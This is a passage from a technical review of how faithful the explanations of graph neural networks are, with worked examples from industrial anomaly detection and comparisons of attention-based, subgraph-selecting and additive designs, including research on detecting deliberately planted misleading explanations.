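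In an attack on the water-quality analyser AIT504, a stronger prior removed the edges between unrelated devices. The map was easier to read, but part of it now reflected that prior, just as attention in the French regions followed the similarities that Campagne and colleagues had supplied. The map also marked fewer devices as anomalous.

A strong prior can remove correct edges too. The link between stages 3 and 6 in the DPIT301 attack joins distant parts of the plant, and a prior graph that connects only neighbouring stages would make the network less likely to find it. Koistinen and colleagues kept the prior weak, partly to let the network find such links and partly because they lacked the expertise to build a better one. They expect that a stronger prior would make the maps easier to explain but not necessarily improve detection. Running the detector with and without the prior would show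 an engineer which edges come from the data.

### Chance detections and drift

When STA-GNN used network traffic without the payload, it still detected nine attacks. But Koistinen and colleagues found that the alarms always pointed to the wrong controllers and that the attention edges made no sense, so they concluded that the detector had found the attacks by chance. At one false alarm per 1,000 readings, four days of data would produce about 35 false alarms, and some are bound to fall within an attack. The explanations helped the engineers judge the detector, although they would have been useless to an operator.

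The usual accuracy scores can hide this kind of failure. In the SWaT data, the attack on P302 produces a large share of the anomalous readings, so a detector can get a high F1 score mainly by finding that one attack. Koistinen and colleagues compared STA-GNN with a recurrent autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. The autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.72 but found only two attacks. STA-GNN had a score of 0.77 and found 15 when the researchers chose the threshold to maximise F1. With the threshold based on jumps, it found 20, but its F1 score fell to 0.03 because it raises an alarm only when an attack begins or changes. Bello and colleagues make the same objection to scoring every moment separately.

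An explanation can also become wrong as the plant changes. Koistinen and colleagues applied the detector trained on 2015 data to normal records from 2017. False alarms rose about tenfold, to three or four an hour, and the same few sensors kept causing them, especially the water-quality analyser AIT201. The researchers attribute this to drift but did not examine the signals. An operator who followed these explanations would have checked AIT201 several times an hour during normal operation.

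Resetting the threshold with the 2017 data reduced false alarms to an acceptable level again, but the detector then missed the attacks recorded in 2019. Training a new detector on the 2017 data gave much the same result. The researchers suspect that the testbed's configuration had changed between the recordings. A low false alarm rate therefore doesn't show that the alarms or their explanations are still valid.

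### Treating the deviating sensor as a symptom

In the WADI case and in cascading failures, the sensor with the largest residual was responding to a problem elsewhere. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, XS2C, on this observation. The method treats deviating sensors as symptoms, because a leaking pipe, for example, can produce strange readings at several healthy sensors. It looks for the influence between sensors that has changed.

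XS2C adapts GDN to use a fixed graph, in which an edge means that one sensor's past values help forecast another's. The method counts how often each sensor exceeds its own alarm threshold during the fault, ranks the sensors by count, and cuts the list at the largest gap. If the counts are 90, 85, 20 and 15, the first two sensors are the symptoms.

To find the altered influence, the researchers continue training the network on data from the faulty period, keeping the graph and the embeddings fixed. They then compare each edge's average attention weight before and after:

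$$\Delta\alpha_{ij} = \big|\bar{\alpha}_{ij}^{\text{fault}} - \bar{\alpha}_{ij}^{\text{normal}}\big|$$

An edge whose weight falls from 0.30 to 0.12 scores 0.18, while one that stays close to 0.40 scores near zero. Scoring the change in weight avoids a weakness of the WADI example, where the flow meter may well have had a large weight at the valve during normal operation too.

Logic identifies the possible causes of an alarm, and changes in attention rank them. Suppose a pump supplies a pipe that feeds two tanks, and both tank levels deviate. The graph's paths to tank 1 imply a fault in either the pump's influence on the pipe or the pipe's influence on tank 1. The same reasoning applies to tank 2. A diagnosis has to explain both deviations without including unnecessary faults, so either the pump's influence on the pipe is faulty or the pipe's influence on both tanks is. A large change in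 attention on the edge from pump to pipe would favour the first diagnosis.

Ozgunay and colleagues report that XS2C identifies the true faulty components and ranks them highly, but the method depends on strong assumptions. All sensors must be working, which rules out the falsified flow meter in WADI. Faults must be strong and last long enough to provide training data, so the explanation comes some time after the alarm. Extra training can also shift weight between redundant sensors for no physical reason. Repeating the procedure on a second stretch of normal data would show how much the weights change when nothing is wrong.

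### Explanations without attention

Other methods explain an alarm without using attention weights at all. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, fit a substitute model called KEC to the network's behaviour around one prediction. For a network with *M* layers, the substitute is

$$p(X, A) = e^{\top}\big(N(A)\,X w_1 + N(A^2)\,X w_2 + \cdots + N(A^M)\,X w_M\big)$$

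Here *X* holds the nodes' features, *A* holds the edge strengths, and *e* selects the target node. The power $A^k$ contains the paths of *k* steps, *N* normalises it, and the method fits the weights $w_k$. Every node within *k* steps thus connects directly to the target.

KEC is linear in the readings but not in the edges, because the strengths of successive edges multiply. If a pump affects a tank through two successive edges of strength 1, halving both reduces the effect to a quarter, but a linear model built from the two slopes would predict that no effect remains. Wang and colleagues prove that a graph convolutional network with the usual ReLU function is locally linear in the features when the edges are fixed, but with more than one layer it is not locally linear in the edges.

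They define the faithfulness of a substitute by how well it predicts changes. They alter the features and edges slightly, record the change Δ*F* in the network's output and the change Δ*p* in the substitute's, and average the squared difference:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta p - \Delta F)^2\big]$$

KEC chooses its weights to minimise this quantity, so it should score well on it. Wang and colleagues report that, by this measure, KEC is up to 1,000 times more faithful than earlier methods, including integrated gradients. The theory also assumes a graph convolutional network. Its guarantee does not apply to GDN and STA-GNN, because changing a reading in those models also changes the attention weights.

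Wang and colleagues also applied KEC to an anomaly detector for an industrial control system to understand false alarms. Koistinen and colleagues identify the data as SWaT and call KEC a notable exception, since few researchers have used graph explanation methods on industrial plants. An engineer can check a substitute model of this kind more easily than an attention map, by changing a reading, running both models, and seeing whether the substitute predicted the change in the detector's forecast. But like the attention map, the substitute explains the forecast and leaves out the new reading that set off the alarm.

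Masks are more common in the related field of network intrusion detection. Koistinen and colleagues cite intrusion detectors that use GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. They also cite a comparison by Galli and colleagues (2025) in which GraphMask did particularly well at explaining attacks that flood a network with traffic, but they found little sign that others had adopted GraphMask for intrusion detection or for industrial plants.

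### What a wrong explanation costs

These detectors are all meant to help operators, but the papers on GDN, GraGOD and STA-GNN don't include a test with operators. Deng and Hooi base their claim that their method helps users localise and understand anomalies on a case they analysed themselves. A proper test could give one group of operators the list of residuals alone, a second the list with the real attention map, and a third the list with a map of random weights on the same graph. If the second group found the source no faster than the first, the map would have no practical value. If the third group did as well as the second, any benefit would come from seeing the graph.

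Until someone runs such a test, the recorded attacks can suggest what an operator stands to lose. In one attack on stage 1 of SWaT, the attackers made a tank's level sensor read too high, which could drain the tank and damage its pump. STA-GNN raised an alarm in under two minutes, but the three devices it listed were in stages 3 and 6. The level sensor appeared only in the second alarm, about a minute after the attack ended. An operator who trusted the first list would have spent the remaining five and a half minutes of the attack looking in the wrong part of the plant while the tank drained.

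An operator may also act on the explanation. In the WADI case, the highest score was at a healthy valve whose position seemed not to match the flow. An operator who took the explanation literally might open the valve to make them match. That would change the real flow because of a false reading. It would also shrink the residual, because the network had forecast an open valve. The alarm could then stop while the falsified meter remained in use, and the operator would have reason to think the problem was solved.

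Too many false alarms teach operators to ignore the system. Koistinen and colleagues cite a view that even one false alarm in six months can be excessive in industry, and STA-GNN's setting would allow more than 1,500 in that time. A convincing attention map can instead lead operators to trust the system too much. In the FIT401 case, the cluster of flow meters seems to reveal something about the plant, but the map doesn't show that the graph had already linked those meters. Koistinen and colleagues plan to have language models turn attention maps into written explanations for people without expert knowledge. Fluent explanations would make the maps easier to use, but they would also make a wrong map more persuasive to the people least able to notice the mistake.

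## Can a network be built so that its explanation is reliable?

Operators would be less likely to act on a wrong explanation if the network's design guaranteed some property of that explanation. Some researchers make attention weights more stable. Others have the network base its prediction on only a selected part of the graph, or compute it as a sum with one term for each node.

### Attention that resists small changes

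A few extra edges can change a GAT's attention weights and its predictions. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, respond with a method called FGAI, short for Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation. Hu and colleagues published the journal version in 2025. FGAI replaces the attention weights *w* of a trained network with new weights *w̃* that should meet four conditions:

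- **Similar ranking:** the neighbours with the largest new weights are mostly those with the largest old weights.
- **Stable ranking:** a small change ρ in the new weights leaves most of the top neighbours the same.
- **Similar prediction:** the new weights give nearly the same prediction as the old ones.
- **Stable prediction:** a small change δ in the new weights barely affects the prediction.

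In symbols, the conditions are

$$V_{k_1}(\tilde w, w) \ge \beta_1, \quad V_{k_2}(\tilde w, \tilde w + \rho) \ge \beta_2, \quad D\big(y(\tilde w), y(w)\big) \le \alpha_1, \quad D\big(y(\tilde w), y(\tilde w + \delta)\big) \le \alpha_2$$

where $V_k$ is the share of the *k* largest entries that two lists of weights have in common, *y*(*w*) is the prediction with weights *w*, and *D* measures how far apart two predictions are. The second and fourth conditions must hold for every change up to a set size *R*.

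A similar ranking of the weights is not enough by itself. Hu and colleagues give an example in which weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.9, 0.051 and 0.049. The order is the same, but with the messages from the earlier three-neighbour example (0.1, 5 and −2), the output would fall from 1.15 to 0.25.

Training turns the four conditions into four penalties:

$$\min_{\tilde w}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(y(\tilde w), y(w)\big) + \lambda_1 L_{k_1}(w, \tilde w) + \lambda_2 \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le R} D\big(y(\tilde w), y(\tilde w + \delta)\big) + \lambda_3 \max_{\lVert\rho\rVert \le R} L_{k_2}(\tilde w, \tilde w + \rho)\Big]$$

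The software searches for the most damaging changes δ and ρ within the allowed size, adjusts *w̃* to reduce the total, and repeats. The overlap $V_k$ is a count, so it has no useful gradient for training. Hu and colleagues therefore replace it with $L_k$, which sums the differences between two lists of weights over the top *k* entries of each list and divides by 2*k*.

This substitute makes sense for comparing the new weights with the old ones, but it causes a problem in the last penalty. The lists *w̃* and *w̃* + ρ differ by ρ, so the penalty measures the size of the change and not whether it alters the ranking. Suppose *k* = 1 and the change moves 0.03 from the first neighbour to the second. This reverses their order if the weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, but not if they are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The penalty is 0.03 in both cases. As written, it does not favour the more stable weights,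 so any gain in stability probably comes from the other penalties.

Hu and colleagues tested FGAI by attaching new edges and new neighbours to a few randomly chosen nodes. They compared it with ordinary networks and with networks trained to withstand deliberate disturbances (adversarial training). The table shows F1 scores for classifying nodes with a GAT, before and after these additions.

| Dataset | Ordinary GAT | Adversarial training | FGAI |
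|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Photo | 0.82 → 0.24 | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.87 → 0.86 |
| Amazon-CS | 0.77 → 0.37 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.95 → 0.73 | 0.95 → 0.79 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| ogbn-arXiv | 0.68 → 0.07 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.68 → 0.68 |

FGAI's predictions hardly changed. On Amazon-Photo, its attention weights shifted about a fifth as much as the ordinary GAT's. But adversarial training achieved almost the same result without any penalty on the ranking.

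They also removed edges in order of attention weight. On the altered Amazon-Photo graph, FGAI's accuracy fell almost six times as fast when they removed high-weight edges as when they removed low-weight ones. With the ordinary GAT, removing low-weight edges from the altered graph improved accuracy, so some of those edges must have been reducing it. On the original graphs, FGAI and the ordinary GAT behaved almost identically in this test.

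That similarity follows from the first condition, which ties the new weights to the old ones. In the three-neighbour example, neighbour A had the largest weight but contributed the least. New weights equal to the old ones would reproduce the ranking and the prediction exactly, and would also meet the two stability conditions if the permitted changes were small enough. The explanation would be stable but still rank the wrong neighbour first. In the French electricity networks, too, retraining left the attention ranking almost unchanged while the regions' influence changed a great deal.

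### Attention between concepts

Attention weights might tell an operator more if the messages themselves had a readable meaning. Magister and Liò designed their Concept Graph Convolution for this purpose. Each node has an ordinary representation *u* and a concept vector *q*, which gives its degree of membership in a set of learned concepts. A tank might be 0.9 "filling" and 0.1 "draining", for instance. The layer mixes the two representations, and it also mixes two kinds of edge weight:

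$$h_i = (1 - \eta)\, u_i W + \eta\, q_i W, \qquad w_{ij} = (1 - \gamma)\, \tilde A_{ij} + \gamma\, \alpha_{ij}$$

The weight $\tilde A_{ij}$ depends only on how many neighbours the two nodes have, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight computed from the nodes' concept vectors. If $\tilde A_{ij}$ is 0.25, $\alpha_{ij}$ is 0.6 and γ is 0.8, the edge gets a weight of 0.53. After each layer, a softmax turns the result into new concept memberships, so an engineer can follow how a node's concepts change from layer to layer.

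Magister and Liò present the learned value of γ as a measure of how much the graph's structure matters compared with neighbouring concepts. However, training penalises γ and η for differing from 0.8, so a value near 0.8 may reflect the penalty more than the data. The ordinary representation still carries information that the concepts don't show. A "pure" version of the layer removes it.

They report accuracy competitive with standard networks. To judge the explanations, they checked how well the concepts predict the label and inspected the concepts by eye. Neither check shows whether a neighbour with a large concept attention weight has a large effect on the prediction.

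### Why select part of the graph?

A prediction that depends on every sensor has no short explanation that is strictly faithful. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* for classifiers that never give two different neighbourhoods the same representation. They call an explanation strictly faithful if every change inside it affects the output and no change outside it does. The only such explanation for a node's prediction is everything that can reach the node through message passing. With two layers, the explanation for the tank in the four-sensor plant would be all four sensors, whatever the network had learned.

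Self-explaining networks try to avoid this by ignoring part of the graph. An extractor *e* selects a subgraph, and a classifier *g* makes the prediction from it:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

GSAT, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the selection random. Its extractor gives each edge a probability *p*, and during training the edge stays in the graph with that probability. An edge with *p* = 0.7 is missing in 30% of draws, so the classifier can't rely on it. An edge that the classifier always needs has to have a probability close to 1. A penalty discourages the extractor from giving many edges such a high probability:

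$$\sum_{\text{edges}} \Big[p \log \frac{p}{r} + (1 - p) \log \frac{1 - p}{1 - r}\Big]$$

This measures how far the probabilities depart from a default value *r*, and so limits how much information the selection can carry about the graph. With *r* = 0.7 and natural logarithms, the penalty for an edge is 0 at *p* = 0.7, 0.36 at *p* = 1 and 1.20 at *p* = 0. Edges that don't help the prediction therefore tend towards 0.7, not 0, so an operator who saw a score of 0.7 might wrongly think the edge was important.

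Prototype models select evidence by comparing the input with learned examples. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) describes one such model, ProtGNN. It first computes a representation of the input graph with an ordinary GNN, which may be a GAT. It then compares this representation with prototypes, which are representations of training examples or parts of them, and predicts the class from the similarities. The explanation is the part of the input that matched a prototype. If a plant's readings resembled a stored example of a blocked pipe, ProtGNN could show the operator the example and the matching sensors.

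### Comparison with random subgraphs

Christiansen and colleagues tested ProtGNN, another prototype model called PIGNN, and GISST, which learns a sparse selection of edges and features. They compared each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size. Their unfaithfulness score is

$$\mathrm{Unf} = 1 - \exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(p(Y \mid G)\, \Vert\, p(Y \mid E))\big)$$

where KL measures the difference between the class probabilities for the whole graph *G* and those for the explanation *E* alone. A score of 0 means that the explanation alone gives the same probabilities. The table shows some of the results. BBBP and MUTAG are sets of molecules, and each Ba2Motif graph contains either a planted house or a planted ring.

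| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Unf, explanation | Unf, random subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GISST, BBBP | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| PIGNN, BBBP | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| ProtGNN, BBBP | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| ProtGNN, MUTAG | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GISST, Ba2Motif | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| PIGNN, Ba2Motif | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Random subgraphs scored as well on MUTAG as ProtGNN's explanations, which had a perfect score of 0. PIGNN classified every Ba2Motif graph correctly, but its explanations were worse than random subgraphs. Deleting the explanation changed whether PIGNN's prediction was correct in only 1% of cases, compared with 50% for deleting a random subgraph. A second version of PIGNN gave good explanations on the same dataset, scoring 0.03 compared with 0.08 for random subgraphs (lower is better).

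Christiansen and colleagues suggest that prototype models are faithful only at the level of their prototypes. The prediction comes from similarities to the prototypes, but translating those similarities back into nodes and edges is inexact.

The prototypes may also explain little about a class as a whole. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) masked the prototypes that ProtGNN and a similar model, PGIB, weighted most heavily for a class. They report that this affected predictions less than it should have if the prototypes explained the class faithfully. They were also promoting a competing method, GraphOracle, which avoids the slow tree search that ProtGNN uses during training.

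### How information gets around the explanation

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues identify four routes by which unselected parts of a graph can still affect the prediction:

- **Soft scores:** an edge with a score of 0.7 still carries messages, even if the explanation leaves it out.
- **Final pooling:** a prediction for a whole graph may combine the representations of all nodes, including unselected ones.
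- **Mixed features:** the classifier may receive node representations from the extractor, which has already mixed in data from unselected neighbours.
- **Long-range connections:** an extra node linked to every other node can carry data from anywhere in the graph.

Closing these routes helps some networks and harms others. Azzolin and colleagues score faithfulness from 0 to 100, based on how sufficient and how necessary the explanation is. When they restricted GSAT's final pooling to the explanation, faithfulness on one synthetic dataset rose from 60 to 65 and accuracy stayed at 90%. When they forced the scores of unselected edges to exactly 0, accuracy fell to 54% and faithfulness to 22. They attribute this to the difficulty of training with exact zeros. The same change raised the faithfulness of another network, RAGE, from 33 to 46 on two datasets without lowering its accuracy.

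Restricting the classifier to the explanation doesn't make the whole network faithful, because the extractor still receives the full input. If the reading from an unselected sensor changes, the extractor may select different sensors, which can change the prediction.

### A label hidden in the choice of nodes

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are identical in all graphs and so carry no information about the answer.

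The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node if not. The classifier receives only the selected node, but it is always right because it has learned that violet means "more blue". The extractor has already solved the task, and its choice of node encodes the answer. The explanation consists of one violet node, although the answer came entirely from the red and blue nodes.

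Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that GSAT and four other designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way if the extractor uses only two score values. A penalty on the amount of selected information doesn't prevent it, because one bit is enough to convey a choice between two classes. A plant could have the same problem if two spare sensors gave constant readings. The extractor could mark one when the pump is on and the other when it is off, and the pump gauge would never appear in an explanation. Soft scores could carry more information. In principle, a score of 0.43 on a single constant sensor could encode a numerical forecast of 4.3.

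A supplier could plant such explanations on purpose. The researchers trained networks to predict well while penalising them for giving high scores to anything except a chosen set of irrelevant nodes. The table shows the results for GSAT, with an F1 score for how closely its explanations matched the chosen nodes.

| Task | Nodes chosen as the explanation | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, manipulated | Match |
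|---|---|---|---|---|
| More blue or more red | Green and violet nodes | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| Handwritten digits | Background pixels | 94.7 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| Film reviews | Punctuation | 84.0 | 82.6 | 97.2 |

Accuracy barely fell, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would not notice. The method can also produce explanations that closely match what people expect while the network relies on other attributes, so someone could use it to hide a network's reliance on a protected attribute.

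Such explanations also appeared without any manipulation. A design called SMGNN classified 86.8% of the digits correctly on average but highlighted the background. GSAT, trained on the same images, highlighted the digits. On film reviews, GSAT marked the entire graph, which is enough to make the prediction but useless as an explanation. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues note that training can avoid the hidden code, but whoever trains the network doesn't control whether it does.

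### Looking for a hidden code

Some fidelity tests fail to detect the code. If a graph has three red nodes and two blue ones, the extractor selects the green node as the explanation. A test that keeps only the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, which counts as a tie. The extractor also selects the green node for a tie, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation passes.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues therefore test many graphs between the explanation *R* and the full graph *G*. Their measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), is

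$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\ g(e(G'))\big)$$

where *d* is the difference between two predictions. In the example, removing two red nodes leaves one red and two blue. The extractor now selects violet, the prediction flips, and the test rejects the explanation. The test runs the extractor again on each altered graph, which exposes any dependence on nodes that the explanation left out.

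Trying every subgraph is impractical, so the experiments tried 50 per explanation. For manipulated GSAT networks, EST rejected 49% of the explanations on the colour task and all of them on the digits. On the colour task, ordinary Fid⁻ rejected 12% and robust fidelity 11%. Trying more subgraphs raised EST's rate on that task to about 65%, so an explanation that passes may still be false. EST can also reject a good explanation when an altered graph is unlike the training data, and it can't detect irrelevant nodes added to a correct explanation.

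Requiring a very small explanation can make it unfaithful. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks the smallest subgraph that is enough to determine the class has zero faithfulness, because a faithful explanation includes every possible cause of the prediction. If two pump gauges are redundant, for example, the smallest explanation contains only one gauge, but a faithful explanation contains both.

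### A forecast as a sum

Graph neural additive networks don't select nodes at all. They give each node its own term and add the terms up. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues introduced the design, called GNAN, in 2024. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, extend it to nodes described by long lists of numbers. For one feature group, the value computed for node *i* is

$$h_i = \sum_{j} \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\ \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1 + d_{ij}}\right) f(x_j)$$

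where $d_{ij}$ is the number of edges on the shortest path between *i* and *j*, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of nodes at that distance from *i*. The function *f* turns a node's data into a number, and ρ sets how quickly influence changes with distance. Both are learned. The network has no repeated rounds of message passing, so data from different nodes never mix before the sum.

Suppose the small plant has only its pump, pipe and tank sensors, and ρ leaves its input unchanged. The forecast for the tank could be:

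| Sensor | Distance | Distance weight | *f* of its readings | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pipe | 1 | 1/2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Pump | 2 | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Forecast | | | | 4.3 |

The explanation "2.5 from the tank, 1.5 from the pipe and 0.3 from the pump" is exact because it is the calculation itself. If the pump's readings change and *f* rises from 0.9 to 1.5, the pump's term rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the forecast from 4.3 to 4.5. The forecast would rise by the same 0.2 whatever the other two sensors read. A change in the pump's readings can't alter the pipe's term, whereas in a GAT it could alter the pipe's weight. If they used the same baseline, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values would all give a sensor the same score, which is its current term minus its term at the baseline.

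A sensor with a small term can still matter. The pump adds only 0.3 now, but it could add 2 at a different pressure. The distance weights also depend on the graph. Removing the pipe node would cut the pump off from the tank, so the forecast would lose both terms and fall by 1.8, more than the pipe's own term of 1.5.

### What the sum can't express

The pump's term depends only on the pump's readings, so a sum can't switch that term off when a closed valve stops the pump from affecting the tank. A sum also can't express that either of the two redundant gauges is enough, a limitation it shares with the linear substitute model fitted earlier.

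Kor Sade and colleagues measured how this restriction affects accuracy in a system that answers biomedical questions. The system retrieves part of a knowledge graph, and an encoder turns that part into input for a language model, which writes the answer. They compared their additive encoder with three ordinary GNNs. The table shows the share of questions for which the first answer was correct, when the system searched for nodes one step or up to three steps from its starting points.

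| Encoder | One step | Up to three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.297 | 0.282 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| Graph isomorphism network (GIN) | 0.292 | 0.341 |
| Additive network | 0.285 | 0.293 |

The additive encoder was only slightly worse with one-step retrieval. With up to three steps, it did about as well as two of the ordinary networks, but GIN's share of correct answers was 4.8 percentage points higher. Kor Sade and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between nodes that a sum can't represent. The additive network for French electricity demand was also less accurate than ordinary graph networks.

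The exact terms apply only to the encoder. The language model also receives the retrieved graph as text, and the terms don't show how it uses either that text or the encoder's output. When Kor Sade and colleagues kept only the 25 nodes with the largest terms, the share of correct answers in the three-step setting fell from 0.293 to 0.212. Many of the discarded nodes linked the high-scoring ones, and the researchers conclude that nodes with small terms can still be structurally important. But discarding nodes also removed their text from the language model's input, so the fall doesn't show how much the encoder needed them.

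Feature groups also limit how detailed the explanation can be. If an engineer puts a sensor's twelve past readings into one group, the network can learn interactions among them, but the explanation has a single term for all twelve. Putting each reading in its own group would show its contribution but prevent the network from learning those interactions.

### Guarantees and remaining tests

| Design | Guarantee | What an engineer still has to test |
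|---|---|---|
| FGAI | If its four conditions hold, small changes to the weights barely affect the top neighbours or the prediction | Whether training achieved the conditions, and whether the top neighbours influence the forecast most |
| Selected subgraph | If no data leak around the selection, the classifier uses only the selected part | Whether the selection itself depends on sensors outside it |
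| Additive network | The terms add up exactly to the model's output before any later processing | Whether the forecasts are accurate enough, and what later stages do with the sum |

An engineer can test a selected subgraph in a plant by keeping the selected sensors' readings fixed, replacing the others with readings recorded at a similar time of day, and running both the extractor and the classifier again. If the forecast changes by more than the plant can tolerate, the explanation has left out something that the network used. Running only the classifier on the old selection would miss any information that the extractor encodes in its choice of sensors.

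For an additive network, the most useful comparison is with an ordinary GNN trained on the same records. If the ordinary network is more accurate mainly when valves are closed or pumps are switching, the additive network probably lacks an interaction that matters at those times. To capture an interaction between a valve and a pump, the engineer would have to merge them into one node before putting their readings into one feature group, because the network adds up separate terms for different nodes. The group could then represent the interaction, but the two devices would share a single term.
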